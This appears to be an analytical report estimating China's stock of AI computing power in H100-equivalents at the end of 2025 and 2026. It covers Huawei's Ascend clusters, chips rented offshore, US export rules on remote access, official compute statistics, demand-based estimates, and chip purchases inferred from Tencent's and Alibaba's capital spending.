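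The main example is CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 910Cs across 16 racks. Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit speed (thousand trillion operations per second) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| HBM capacity (TB) | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
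| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power (kW) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |

Liao concludes that critics are wrong to compare a single Huawei chip with a single Nvidia chip. Chinese buyers who can't get Nvidia's best systems may accept a worse one that they can buy and maintain. The main drawback is that Huawei's CloudMatrix uses about 2.3 times as much power for the same arithmetic speed.

The comparison is sound for rated speed, but it doesn't justify raising the estimate of China's stock. CloudMatrix's higher speed comes from having more than five times as many chips, and the H100e total already includes them all. Good links between the chips can only help them reach more of their rated speed.

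Many Ascends also weren't in these 384-chip systems in 2025. Zhang reports in *华为全联接大会* that Huawei, which calls the design the Atlas 900, had deployed just over 300 of them by September. Fully equipped, they would contain about 115,000 910Cs, less than a fifth of the number Patel and colleagues expected for the year.

Huawei plans much larger systems, beginning with one of 8,192 chips in late 2026. Epoch AI doubts that they will behave like a single machine. In an NVL72, every chip can send data to any other at full speed, even when all are sending at once. Huawei can't provide this for thousands of chips, so data between distant chips has to pass through shared links that may be congested. Keeping most communication between neighbouring chips can reduce the problem, but this depends on the model and on good software. Huawei has not published figures on how its network performs when all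 the chips are busy.

Huawei's software, CANN, is also much less mature than Nvidia's equivalent programming tools, CUDA, which have benefited from years of use by leading AI companies. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. CANN could improve if more developers use it, especially now that those in China have fewer alternatives.

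The effect of these problems varies by workload. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the rated speed of a 950DT. In inference, the GB300 does only about three times as much work, because memory bandwidth matters more and the 950DT has half as much as the GB300. In training, the GB300 does eight to ten times as much work. This implies that the share of its rated speed an Ascend achieves in training is only 50–60% as large as the Nvidia chip's. These ratios come from Cunningham's model rather than side-by-side tests, but they are consistent with DeepSeek's experience.

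Huawei reported about 30% utilisation when training its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascends. The best evidence of larger training runs on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company that says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators without having to go back to an earlier saved version. Cunningham finds this technically plausible. Meituan said each chip had less than 80 gigabytes of memory, which rules out the 910C and suggests the older 910B or something similar. If they were 910Bs, 50,000 would equal about 17,000 H100e. Meituan didn't publish the utilisation or the time lost to failures, so the run shows that training on this scale is possible but not how efficient it is.

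Other reports concern post-training, the smaller stage in which developers refine a model after its main training. The Shenzhen government says that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs post-trained one of DeepSeek's largest models (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training, which is much more complex, according to Feng (2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*).

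DeepSeek now also wants to use more domestic chips for training, with deliveries from Huawei expected between late 2026 and early 2027, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training*. Until developers publish results from training on these chips, it would be reasonable to count Huawei's chips at their full H100e for inference but at only 50–60% of it for training. The 701,000 H100e that Huawei had supplied by the end of 2025 would then be worth about 350,000 to 420,000 H100e of Nvidia chips in a large training run.

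## Compute that Chinese companies own or rent abroad

Chinese companies also use accelerators outside the mainland, including Nvidia chips that US rules stop them from buying. ChinaTalk estimates this offshore compute at about 1.03 million H100e, more than it estimates Chinese chip designers had supplied in total by the end of 2025. The offshore figure is the least certain part of ChinaTalk's national total, with a 90% interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e.

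### Who owns and controls the chips

A Chinese company can run its own data centre abroad, have a partner build a cluster for it, or rent from an ordinary cloud provider. It owns the chips only in the first case.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who controls them | Where they belong in a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own data centre abroad | The Chinese company, through a subsidiary | The subsidiary, under the host country's laws | Chinese holdings, listed as offshore |
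| Cluster built by a partner | The partner | The partner runs the hardware, and the Chinese customer decides what it computes | Chinese use, but not Chinese holdings |
| Ordinary cloud rental | The cloud provider | The provider, which can give the capacity to someone else when the contract ends | Chinese use, only while the rental lasts |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts rented chips under the cloud companies that own them. An estimate that includes chips rented by Chinese companies in China's total must subtract them from the owners' totals to avoid counting them twice in the world total.

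Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects Chinese customers to use much of South-East Asia's new computing capacity, which they have reserved in contracts of five to seven years. An Nvidia accelerator is likely to last about that long, so the customer may get most of a chip's working life without owning it. But the chip's owner can still cut off access, which is much harder to do to a chip in China.

There is little evidence of how many chips Chinese companies own abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* cites a single unnamed South China Morning Post source who put purchases through foreign subsidiaries in the hundreds of thousands. The article refers to both servers and chips, but the figure almost certainly means chips. If it meant servers with eight chips each, even 200,000 would contain 1.6 million chips, more than half of the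 3 million Blackwells that Nvidia had disclosed by October 2025. If it means chips, 200,000 Blackwells would equal almost 500,000 H100e, about half of ChinaTalk's median for all offshore compute.

### The best-documented clusters

ByteDance seems to be the largest Chinese user of compute abroad. Its main partner is the American cloud company Oracle, and ChinaTalk calls their cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, the biggest variable in its estimate. The cluster seems to have no confirmed chip count, but one rough forecast from 2026 had the partners' largest South-East Asian cluster, probably the one in Johor, reaching about 250,000 B300-equivalents that summer. That would be 500,000 to 750,000 H100e, counting each of these late Blackwell chips as two to three H100e.

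ByteDance has also rented H100 servers in Malaysia from Aolani Cloud since February 2025, according to *ByteDance's $2.5 billion Malaysia play exposes the limits of AI export controls* (2026). A newer Blackwell cluster from Aolani is for research and development. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* (2026) reports that the cluster has 36,000 chips and that Nvidia confirmed the deal complied with US rules. If the chips are B200s, they equal 83,000 to 90,000 H100e.

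Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Those chips are equivalent to another 35,000 to 38,000 H100e. Together, the Aolani and Tencent clusters make up about an eighth of ChinaTalk's median, so most of the estimate comes from Johor and from rentals with much less documentation.

The smuggling and remote-access counts may overlap. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling, also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The chips that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites may belong in the remote-access count. The missing ones are already in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, so a remote-access estimate based on all of Megaspeed's imports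 would count them twice.

### How ChinaTalk gets to 1.03 million

ChinaTalk's estimate comes from a Monte Carlo model that gives each known project a range of possible sizes, starting with the clusters built for ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in South-East Asia. The range is narrow for a few sites with confirmed chip counts, such as that of the Chinese company INF Tech. ChinaTalk then adds ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and other reports, and applies a multiplier to account for undiscovered access.

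The multiplier affects this estimate much as the detection rate affects the smuggling estimate. If the known sites had 700,000 H100e, a multiplier of 1.2 would give 840,000 and a multiplier of 2 would give 1.4 million. It is hard to say which is closer, because lawful rentals don't lead to indictments or seizures. Customs records can show that a server went to Malaysia, but not who uses it over the internet. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

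JPMorgan found that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% after the export controls began, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. The rise is consistent with a growing trade in rented compute, but a billing address does not show where the chips went or who uses them.

ChinaTalk calls remote access "the mother of all uncertainties", but the high end of its 90% interval is only three times the low end, about the same ratio as in its estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 (176,000 to 565,000). The interval for remote access should probably be wider.

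### The ceiling of 9 million

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that about 9 million H100e are available to rent. It starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the chips that cloud companies set aside for leading American AI developers leaves 11 million. King then sorts through Nvidia's smaller customers to reach the final estimate.

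The 9 million is an upper bound on what Chinese companies could rent, and King does not think they rent anything close to it. Her lower bound, based on reported deals, is 670,000 H100e, which she considers more likely if the reports are accurate. Chinese companies would have to rent about 7% of the 9 million to reach King's lower bound and 11% to reach ChinaTalk's median. Neither share is implausible, so the upper bound does little to narrow the estimate.

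King's estimate of 670,000 and ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million are compatible, since a multiplier of about 1.5 would explain the difference if both had found the same sites. Their agreement is only modest evidence for either estimate, because both rely on press reports about the same few companies.

King also writes that cloud rental could already be increasing China's compute by over 60%. For 670,000 H100e to be that large an increase, China's own stock could be at most about 1.1 million. ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million inside China, which would make the increase about 37%.

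### Whether distance prevents training

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the offshore chips for large-scale training, because of latency, the delay in sending data over a network. A reader commented on the article that latency should not be a barrier and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad probably matter more.

Latency doesn't prevent a developer in China from training a model on chips in Johor. The chips constantly exchange data with one another during training, but they can all be in the same building. The developer only has to send instructions and training data and collect the finished model. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, is 60 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in about 13 hours. Latency would matter if a developer tried to combine chips in Johor and Beijing in one tightly connected run, because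 a message takes roughly a tenth of a second to go there and back.

Developers' behaviour also contradicts ChinaTalk's claim. Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. TechSpot quotes a Singapore-based data-centre executive who calls renting abroad "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who want the best hardware and need to comply with export rules.

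The data-export argument is plausible but probably applies to only part of the work. Much of the text used to train a language model comes from the public web, and developers can collect it outside China. Conversations with Chinese users are more sensitive, and they are most useful for refining a model and for serving those users. This would encourage companies to do the main training abroad and keep some of the later work in China.

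Foreign control seems to be the more serious limit, because a training run can occupy a cluster for months and the developer may lose access to it if the provider's government changes the rules.

### What US law allows

The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* on 31 May 2026. The guidance clarifies that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer is in another country.

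Wing VC says BIS "extended" licensing that day, but according to BIS the requirement dates from November 2023. The confusion arose because the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made it part of a new worldwide requirement, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. As a result, Chinese subsidiaries may have been getting the best American chips for almost a year, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The guidance lets legitimate data centres keep using their installed chips until further notice, so it limits new purchases without reducing the existing stock.

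The May guidance did not mention rental. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was outside its rules because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

BIS changed its policy with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on chip sales. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it gives a company with a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The limit applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share work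 and covers access through intermediaries.

Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates a total processing performance of 790 million with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or just over 300 B200s. The Aolani cluster is more than 100 times the limit. A company would need about 130 unconnected data centres to rent 100,000 H100e without crossing it.

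Under this control, suppliers therefore need a licence for new clusters large enough for serious training, but not for small rentals. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying American companies. Oracle may be able to use that exclusion for chips in Johor, but the separate limit on serving ByteDance would still apply.

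The legal status of older rentals is less clear. Carnegie Endowment described them in May as neither secret nor illicit. BIS now says its rules have prohibited them since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). This position is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice, and WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to expand its powers, apparently because it thought the bill was needed.

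The House passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The bill would let the Commerce Department require a licence if it found that remote access threatened national security, according to Senator McCormick's office (2025), but it would not ban rental outright.

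Congress may act through another bill first. The AI Overwatch Act also contains provisions against remote access. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass.

### Offshore compute in late 2026

The November rule came too late to prevent much of the year's growth. A week earlier, *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (International Business Times, 2026) described Chinese companies hurrying to reserve capacity before Congress acted.

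The ByteDance–Oracle cluster, Aolani's Blackwells and Tencent's Japanese deal add up to about 620,000 to 880,000 H100e, if the forecast for the ByteDance–Oracle cluster was right. Adding 50% for Alibaba, smaller companies and undiscovered rentals gives 930,000 to 1.3 million. The 50% is a guess and may be too low, so 1 to 1.5 million H100e seems a reasonable central range for late 2026, uncertain by about a factor of two.

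Growth will probably be slower in 2027, both because of the licence requirement and because Nvidia has said it will no longer sell to companies that rent more than half of their accelerators to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit. The total could also fall quickly if BIS acts on its claim that the older rentals are unlawful, because a provider can cut off a customer without moving any chips.

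## Adding up the national total and checking it

The four channels add up to about 2 million H100e in mainland China at the end of 2025, or about 3 million with offshore compute. For the end of 2026, the best central estimates are about 3.2 million in mainland China and 4.4 million with offshore compute. Demand estimates, official statistics and customs data provide checks on these totals, but none is precise enough to narrow the range much.

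### The total for the end of 2025

The table puts ChinaTalk's count beside one assembled from Epoch AI's separate estimates for Nvidia's official sales, Huawei's output and smuggling.

| Channel | ChinaTalk (H100e) | ChinaTalk's 90% interval | Epoch AI (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | about 400,000 (Nvidia only) |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 660,000 |
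| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | about 700,000 (Huawei only) |
| Mainland stock | about 1.8 million | | about 1.8 million |
| Offshore compute | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | not counted |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The two mainland totals are almost identical, but this is weak evidence that they are right because ChinaTalk took its figures for legal imports and Huawei from Epoch AI's data. Those figures make up nearly two-thirds of ChinaTalk's mainland total. In the remaining third, two differences happen to cancel out. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is 208,000 H100e higher, while ChinaTalk includes 204,000 H100e from nine smaller Chinese designers that the Epoch AI column omits.

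Both totals also rely on the same assumed 8-bit speed for Huawei's 910C, so an error in that figure would affect both. If the chip were no faster at 8 bits than at 16, its contribution would halve and both totals would fall by about 250,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk has the more complete count of legal imports and domestic chips, and Epoch AI has the better evidence on smuggling. Combining these figures gives a slightly higher total of 2.03 million H100e on the mainland. Smuggled chips make up about a third of that stock, the same share as in Epoch AI's estimate.

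ChinaTalk adds the low ends of its four channels, and then the high ends, to get a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, which is probably too wide. If the errors in the four channels are independent, a standard approximation narrows the range to about 2.2 to 4 million. Some errors are shared, so the true interval is probably between the two.

### Counting workloads instead of chips

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, estimated how many chips China would need for the AI work it does. He got about 2.8 million H100e, and the two authors did not compare numbers until both had finished. ChinaTalk took the match as a sign that it might be on the right track. Corvino's calculation runs as follows:

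| Step | Main assumption | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise customers | 40% of estimated US demand | 50,000 |
| Surveillance, military and industrial uses | A guess, and his least confident one | 45,000 |
| Recommendation systems, such as Douyin's | Much of the work runs on other kinds of chip | 30,000 |
| Casual users | 300 million people, 1,000 tokens a day each | 1,000 |
| Regular users, video generation, foreign users and the rest | Remainder | about 111,000 |
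| All inference, running continuously | Sum of the above | 237,000 |
| Chips installed for inference | 55% busy at any moment | 431,000 |
| Chips installed for training | 298 million chip-hours a year | 128,000 |
| Minimum installed stock | Inference plus training | 558,000 |
| Whole stock | 20% in use at any moment | 2.8 million |

The enterprise figure starts from OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations had each used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 had each used more than 10 billion. Corvino assumes that one H100e handles 0.8 million tokens an hour, so these customers would keep at least 41,000 H100e busy. He then adds rough guesses for other American suppliers and puts China at 40% of the result.

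For training, he starts with the 2.788 million H800-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and adds 50%, because he thinks Chinese developers understate their computation. He applies the result to five major laboratories, ten medium-sized ones and five state or military-linked ones, then adds video, image and self-driving models. He assumes that training clusters are active for four months a year at 80% utilisation, so each chip supplies 2,336 hours. Dividing the total hours by that figure gives the 128,000 chips.

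The last step, dividing by 20%, seems to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all Chinese chips in use at a given moment. But the 558,000 H100e he divides by it already include idle chips, because he has allowed for quiet hours in inference and for the months when training clusters are unused. The number running is 237,000 for inference plus an average of 34,000 for training. Dividing those 271,000 by 20% gives a stock of about 1.4 million, half his estimate.

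The 20% could instead be the share of chips that operators have put into service. In that case, 2.2 million H100e would be in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. This is hard to believe, since only about 1.2 million H100e reached the mainland through all channels in 2025.

The conversion from tokens to chips is also uncertain. At the rate used for enterprise customers, the casual users would need about 16,000 H100e instead of 1,000. Smaller models could explain some of that difference. China's statistics bureau said in July that the country was using several hundred trillion tokens a day, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. Processing even 200 trillion a day would take 10 million H100e at the enterprise rate, several times the whole stock, but about 670,000 at the rate implied for casual users. A demand estimate therefore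 depends heavily on how much computing a typical token is assumed to need.

Corvino gives a range of 1.9 to 5.6 million H100e, which he gets by varying the final 20% figure between 30% and 10%. The match with the supply-side total adds very little confidence in the 2.8 million estimate.

### Official computing-power figures

Chinese officials publish a national total for "intelligent computing power" in EFLOPS (10^18 arithmetic operations per second). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives 788 EFLOPS for June 2025, measured at 16-bit precision. A reader of ChinaTalk's estimate pointed to a speech on the National Data Administration's website that put the total at 1,590 EFLOPS by the end of 2025. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports an industry ministry figure of 1,882 EFLOPS in April 2026. The latest figure, from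 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), is 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September, up 146% in a year.

Dividing the figure for the end of 2025 by the H100's 16-bit speed gives:

1,590 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12) = about 1.6 million H100e

| Date | EFLOPS | H100e, if measured at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| September 2025 (implied by the later growth rate) | about 1,050 | 1.1 million |
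| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| Reported in April 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |

The 1.6 million figure is about a fifth below the 2 million from the channels, which is good agreement for such different methods if the official figure uses 16-bit speeds. Only the June 2025 figure has a stated precision. If the 1,590 EFLOPS includes 8-bit ratings, or the doubled ratings that makers advertise for calculations that skip zeros, the true total could be as low as 800,000 H100e.

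Coverage is just as uncertain. Nobody outside the government seems to know whether data centres report smuggled chips, whether the total includes small private sites, or whether it counts planned capacity. The series also rises suspiciously fast in the last quarter of 2025, by 540,000 H100e, when deliveries through all channels were probably nearer 300,000. Officials may have used different definitions, or some regions may have reported late.

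Market researchers have their own series, but it is lower than the official one and doesn't settle the matter. The research company IDC and the server maker Inspur project 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, 87.9% more than the year before, according to Global Times. This implies about 1,370 EFLOPS for 2025, compared with the official 1,590. By the end of September, the official total had already passed their full-year 2026 projection.

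The Star's headline makes a comparison with the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. That ranking is no guide to China's stock of AI chips, because it scores systems on a test of 64-bit arithmetic and lists only those with submitted results, which leaves out most commercial AI data centres. The Star acknowledges that the figures are not directly comparable and that the United States publishes no national total to compare with China's.

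### Customs data and China's share of the world

Epoch AI has published two estimates of China's share of AI computing power that seem to conflict. In April 2026, it estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. In October, it used customs records to trace where chips had gone and found that about 10% of the computing power since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

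Different coverage explains most of the gap. The 5% estimate covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and excludes smuggling. It corresponds to roughly 1.1 million of the about 20 million H100e worldwide. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e raises the share to nearly 9%, and adding chips from smaller Chinese designers raises it to just under 10%.

Customs records can also capture smuggled chips, as the trade gap with Malaysia suggests. But they don't cover domestic chips, which never cross a border and make up about 45% of the mainland stock. For those, Epoch AI has to rely on production estimates.

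The check also depends on which date the 10% applies to. At the end of 2025, 10% of the world's computing power was 2 million H100e, the same as the channel total. By mid-2026 the world total had probably reached about 32 million, so 10% would be 3.2 million, somewhat more than the channels can account for at that date.

An older estimate that puts China's share at 15% still circulates. Tao cites it from Epoch AI, along with about 70% for the United States. It appears to come from the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which cover known large systems, so it depends partly on which systems became public. Comparing it with the later 10% therefore doesn't show that China's share has fallen.

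Other evidence does suggest that China's share of the world total fell in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held, the world had about 50 million H100e by the end of 2026. A mainland stock of 3.2 million H100e would be about 6% of that, down from 10% a year earlier. Including offshore compute would raise China's share to 9%.

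ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes a proposal by John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, to limit China's total AI computing power to 10% of America's. If the United States held a constant 72% of the world total, the mainland stock fell from about 14% of the American stock at the end of 2025 to 9% a year later. China would have dropped below the limit even though its own stock grew by more than half.

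### Bringing the total forward to late 2026

The projection starts from the combined mainland figure of 2 million H100e, adds what arrived in 2026 and subtracts what left. All figures are in millions of H100e.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland stock, end of 2025 | 1.50 | 2.03 | 3.00 |
| Domestic production in 2026 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Smuggled in 2026 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
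| H200s that reached the mainland | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Chips that failed or left service | −0.22 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Mainland stock, end of 2026 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Offshore compute | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Total | 3.2 | 4.4 | 6.3 |

The starting stock accounts for most of the spread in the total. Its low and high values combine the intervals for the three mainland channels as if their errors were independent. Domestic production is the largest addition, but its high case looks optimistic because the memory maker CXMT can use only a fifth of the HBM3 it produces, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

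H200s have little effect on the result. Even if Beijing had let in all 600,000 reported to be in Hong Kong, the middle case would rise by less than a fifth. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) found H200 deliveries highly uncertain in August and expected domestic chips to take nearly 90% of China's high-end market in 2026. In the middle case, domestic chips make up 95% of legal additions, or 77% of legal and smuggled additions combined.

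The low case assumes that every legally bought A100, A800 and H800 has stopped working. The middle case removes only a small number of old chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that earlier generations of chips were used to train leading models for about four years. By that standard, the A100s are already too old for frontier training and the first H800s soon will be, but they can still run models for users. None of the cases includes early failures among smuggled or Chinese-made chips. If 5% of the mainland stock at the end of 2025 had failed during the year, the total would fall by another 100,000 H100e.

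Recently delivered chips may not be running yet. The middle case adds about 300,000 H100e a quarter, so a three-month delay between delivery and operation would leave about 2.9 million installed at the end of 2026. The same calculation for the end of September gives 2.6 million, which matches the official total converted at 16 bits. The exact match is luck, but it suggests the middle case is about the right size. At least some smuggled chips have also been installed. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that China has built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, including Blackwells.

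Offshore compute has become easier to track, but the estimates are hard to reconcile. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November 2026, puts rented computing power suitable for frontier training at about 1.2 million H100e. It also finds that sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese added 0.7 million between January and October. Subtracting that growth leaves only 0.5 million for the end of 2025, half of ChinaTalk's earlier estimate. Either the earlier estimate was too high or the new one leaves out many smaller rentals. The high case adds the 0.7 million to the earlier estimate.

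In October, the Institute for Progress estimated a similar national total of 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million accessed remotely, according to ServerNews. Hindustan Times reports that smuggled chips make up about a fifth of the institute's total, or roughly 900,000 H100e, which also matches the middle case. ChinaTalk's new model suggests a larger stock. It puts remote access at about a fifth of China's supply, so if the whole rented pool is about 1.2 million H100e, the total is about 6 million, close to the high case. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative.

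The Institute for Progress expected 8.8 million H100e in 2027, including 2.8 million accessed remotely. The forecast predates the November rule on rented compute, and its remote figure now looks too high.

In Corvino's scenarios for the end of 2026, inference demand doubles, grows fivefold or grows tenfold, which would require about 5, 11 or 22 million H100e respectively at his utilisation rates. Only the doubling is compatible with the supply. If Chinese demand did grow fivefold, in line with global token use, operators must have used their chips much more intensively or served each token with less compute.

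One forecast from the first half of 2026 shows how hard it is to predict even a single year. It expected China to acquire the equivalent of 320,000 B300s, or about 800,000 H100e at 2.5 each, with a 90% interval from 375,000 to 1.5 million. The middle case adds about 1.2 million, which is within that interval. But the forecast was largely wrong about the sources. It expected H200s to supply about 60% of the total, or 480,000 chips, and only 30,000 to 60,000 reached the mainland.

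The forecast also put Huawei's domestic production at about 200,000 H100e, compared with the 700,000 to 880,000 that now seems likely. Part of that gap may come from converting Ascends to H100e at a different rate. The forecast also treated the HBM shortage as the limit on Huawei's output, but Epoch AI attributes more than 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026 to the 950PR, which probably doesn't use HBM.

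## Inferring a company's chips from its capital spending

The national total does not show which companies hold the chips, and the large internet companies rarely publish counts of their own. Tencent and Alibaba do publish their capital spending (capex) every quarter, and most of the recent growth in it has gone to AI. The basic calculation for turning that money into chips is:

chips acquired = capital spending × share spent on AI servers × accelerators' share of server cost ÷ price per chip

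The method can tie purchases to a particular company, which national sales figures can't. But in China the result depends so heavily on which chips the company bought that it is more useful as an upper limit than as a count.

### Where each input comes from

Companies report capital spending in their accounts, but it covers much more than AI. Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2026) counts computer equipment, software, data centres, land, offices and intellectual property as capital spending.

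Companies don't disclose how much of their capital spending goes to AI servers. The closest evidence for Tencent is its "operating" capex, which was 51.8 billion of 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, according to China Internet Watch's *Tencent’s AI bet hardens at RMB10.5B Q2 cost* (2026). That suggests Tencent spent very little on land and offices, but it may still include ordinary servers and software. Tencent's balance sheet gives a lower upper limit on server spending. Its equipment, buildings and construction in progress grew by about 46 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, after 18 billion of depreciation, so it added roughly 64 billion, or three-quarters of its capex for those six months.

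The third input is the accelerators' share of server cost. An eight-H100 server costs 38% more than its bare chips, so the chips account for 72% of its cost. The share is lower for cheaper accelerators, because the rest of the server costs about the same. It has probably also fallen in 2026, because ordinary memory has become much more expensive.

Prices come from press reports, and large customers may pay less than the reported price. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis finding that the largest American cloud companies pay 5–10% less for Nvidia servers than smaller ones do.

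### How Epoch AI checks Microsoft and Meta

Epoch AI estimates the chips owned by American companies mainly from analysts' figures for each company's share of Nvidia's revenue. It checks the estimates for Microsoft and Meta against their capital spending, because both rely mostly on Nvidia. This check is harder to apply to Google and Amazon, because both also spend heavily on chips of their own design and Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses.

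The analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024 and Meta for about 11%. Epoch AI divided each company's implied purchases by its capital spending and got about 30% for 2024. But if Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen while Meta was investing more in AI. Epoch AI thought this unlikely, so it raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 to about 13%.

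Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so 13% of it is $26 billion, which is 36% of Meta's $72 billion in capital spending. The same calculation gives 38% for Microsoft. These percentages include networking equipment, so the share for accelerators alone is somewhat lower.

Epoch AI also did a rough version of the calculation in reverse, estimating Nvidia purchases from capital spending. This gave Meta 11% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 and Microsoft 18%, both about 15% below the shares it adopted. That error is small for this subject, but Meta and Microsoft are easier to estimate because they have one main supplier and its prices are well known.

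### What the Chinese companies spend

Tencent's capital spending was 76.8 billion yuan in 2024, according to Y94 (2025), an American radio station's news page. Later growth rates imply that it spent about 8.7 billion in the second quarter and 17.1 billion in the third, which leaves 51 billion for the first and fourth. Tencent spent another 27.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025.

Alibaba invested 86 billion yuan in the year to March 2025 and 126 billion in the year to March 2026, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies (BOFIT). The table shows the quarters since then, in billions of yuan.

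| Quarter | Tencent | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 19.1 | about 39 |
| July–September 2025 | 13.0 | about 32 |
| October–December 2025 | about 19 | about 55 over two quarters |
| January–March 2026 | 31.9 | (included above) |
| April–June 2026 | 52.8 | about 68 |
| July–September 2026 | 81.4 | 50.5 |

Tencent's latest capital spending figure comes from The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* (2026), and Alibaba's from The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth; profit up*. Several of the other Alibaba figures are inferred from Alibaba (2026) by subtracting free cash flow from operating cash flow, which roughly gives capital spending. The difference is 50.2 billion yuan for July to September 2026, close to the reported 50.5 billion, and about 68 billion for the previous quarter.

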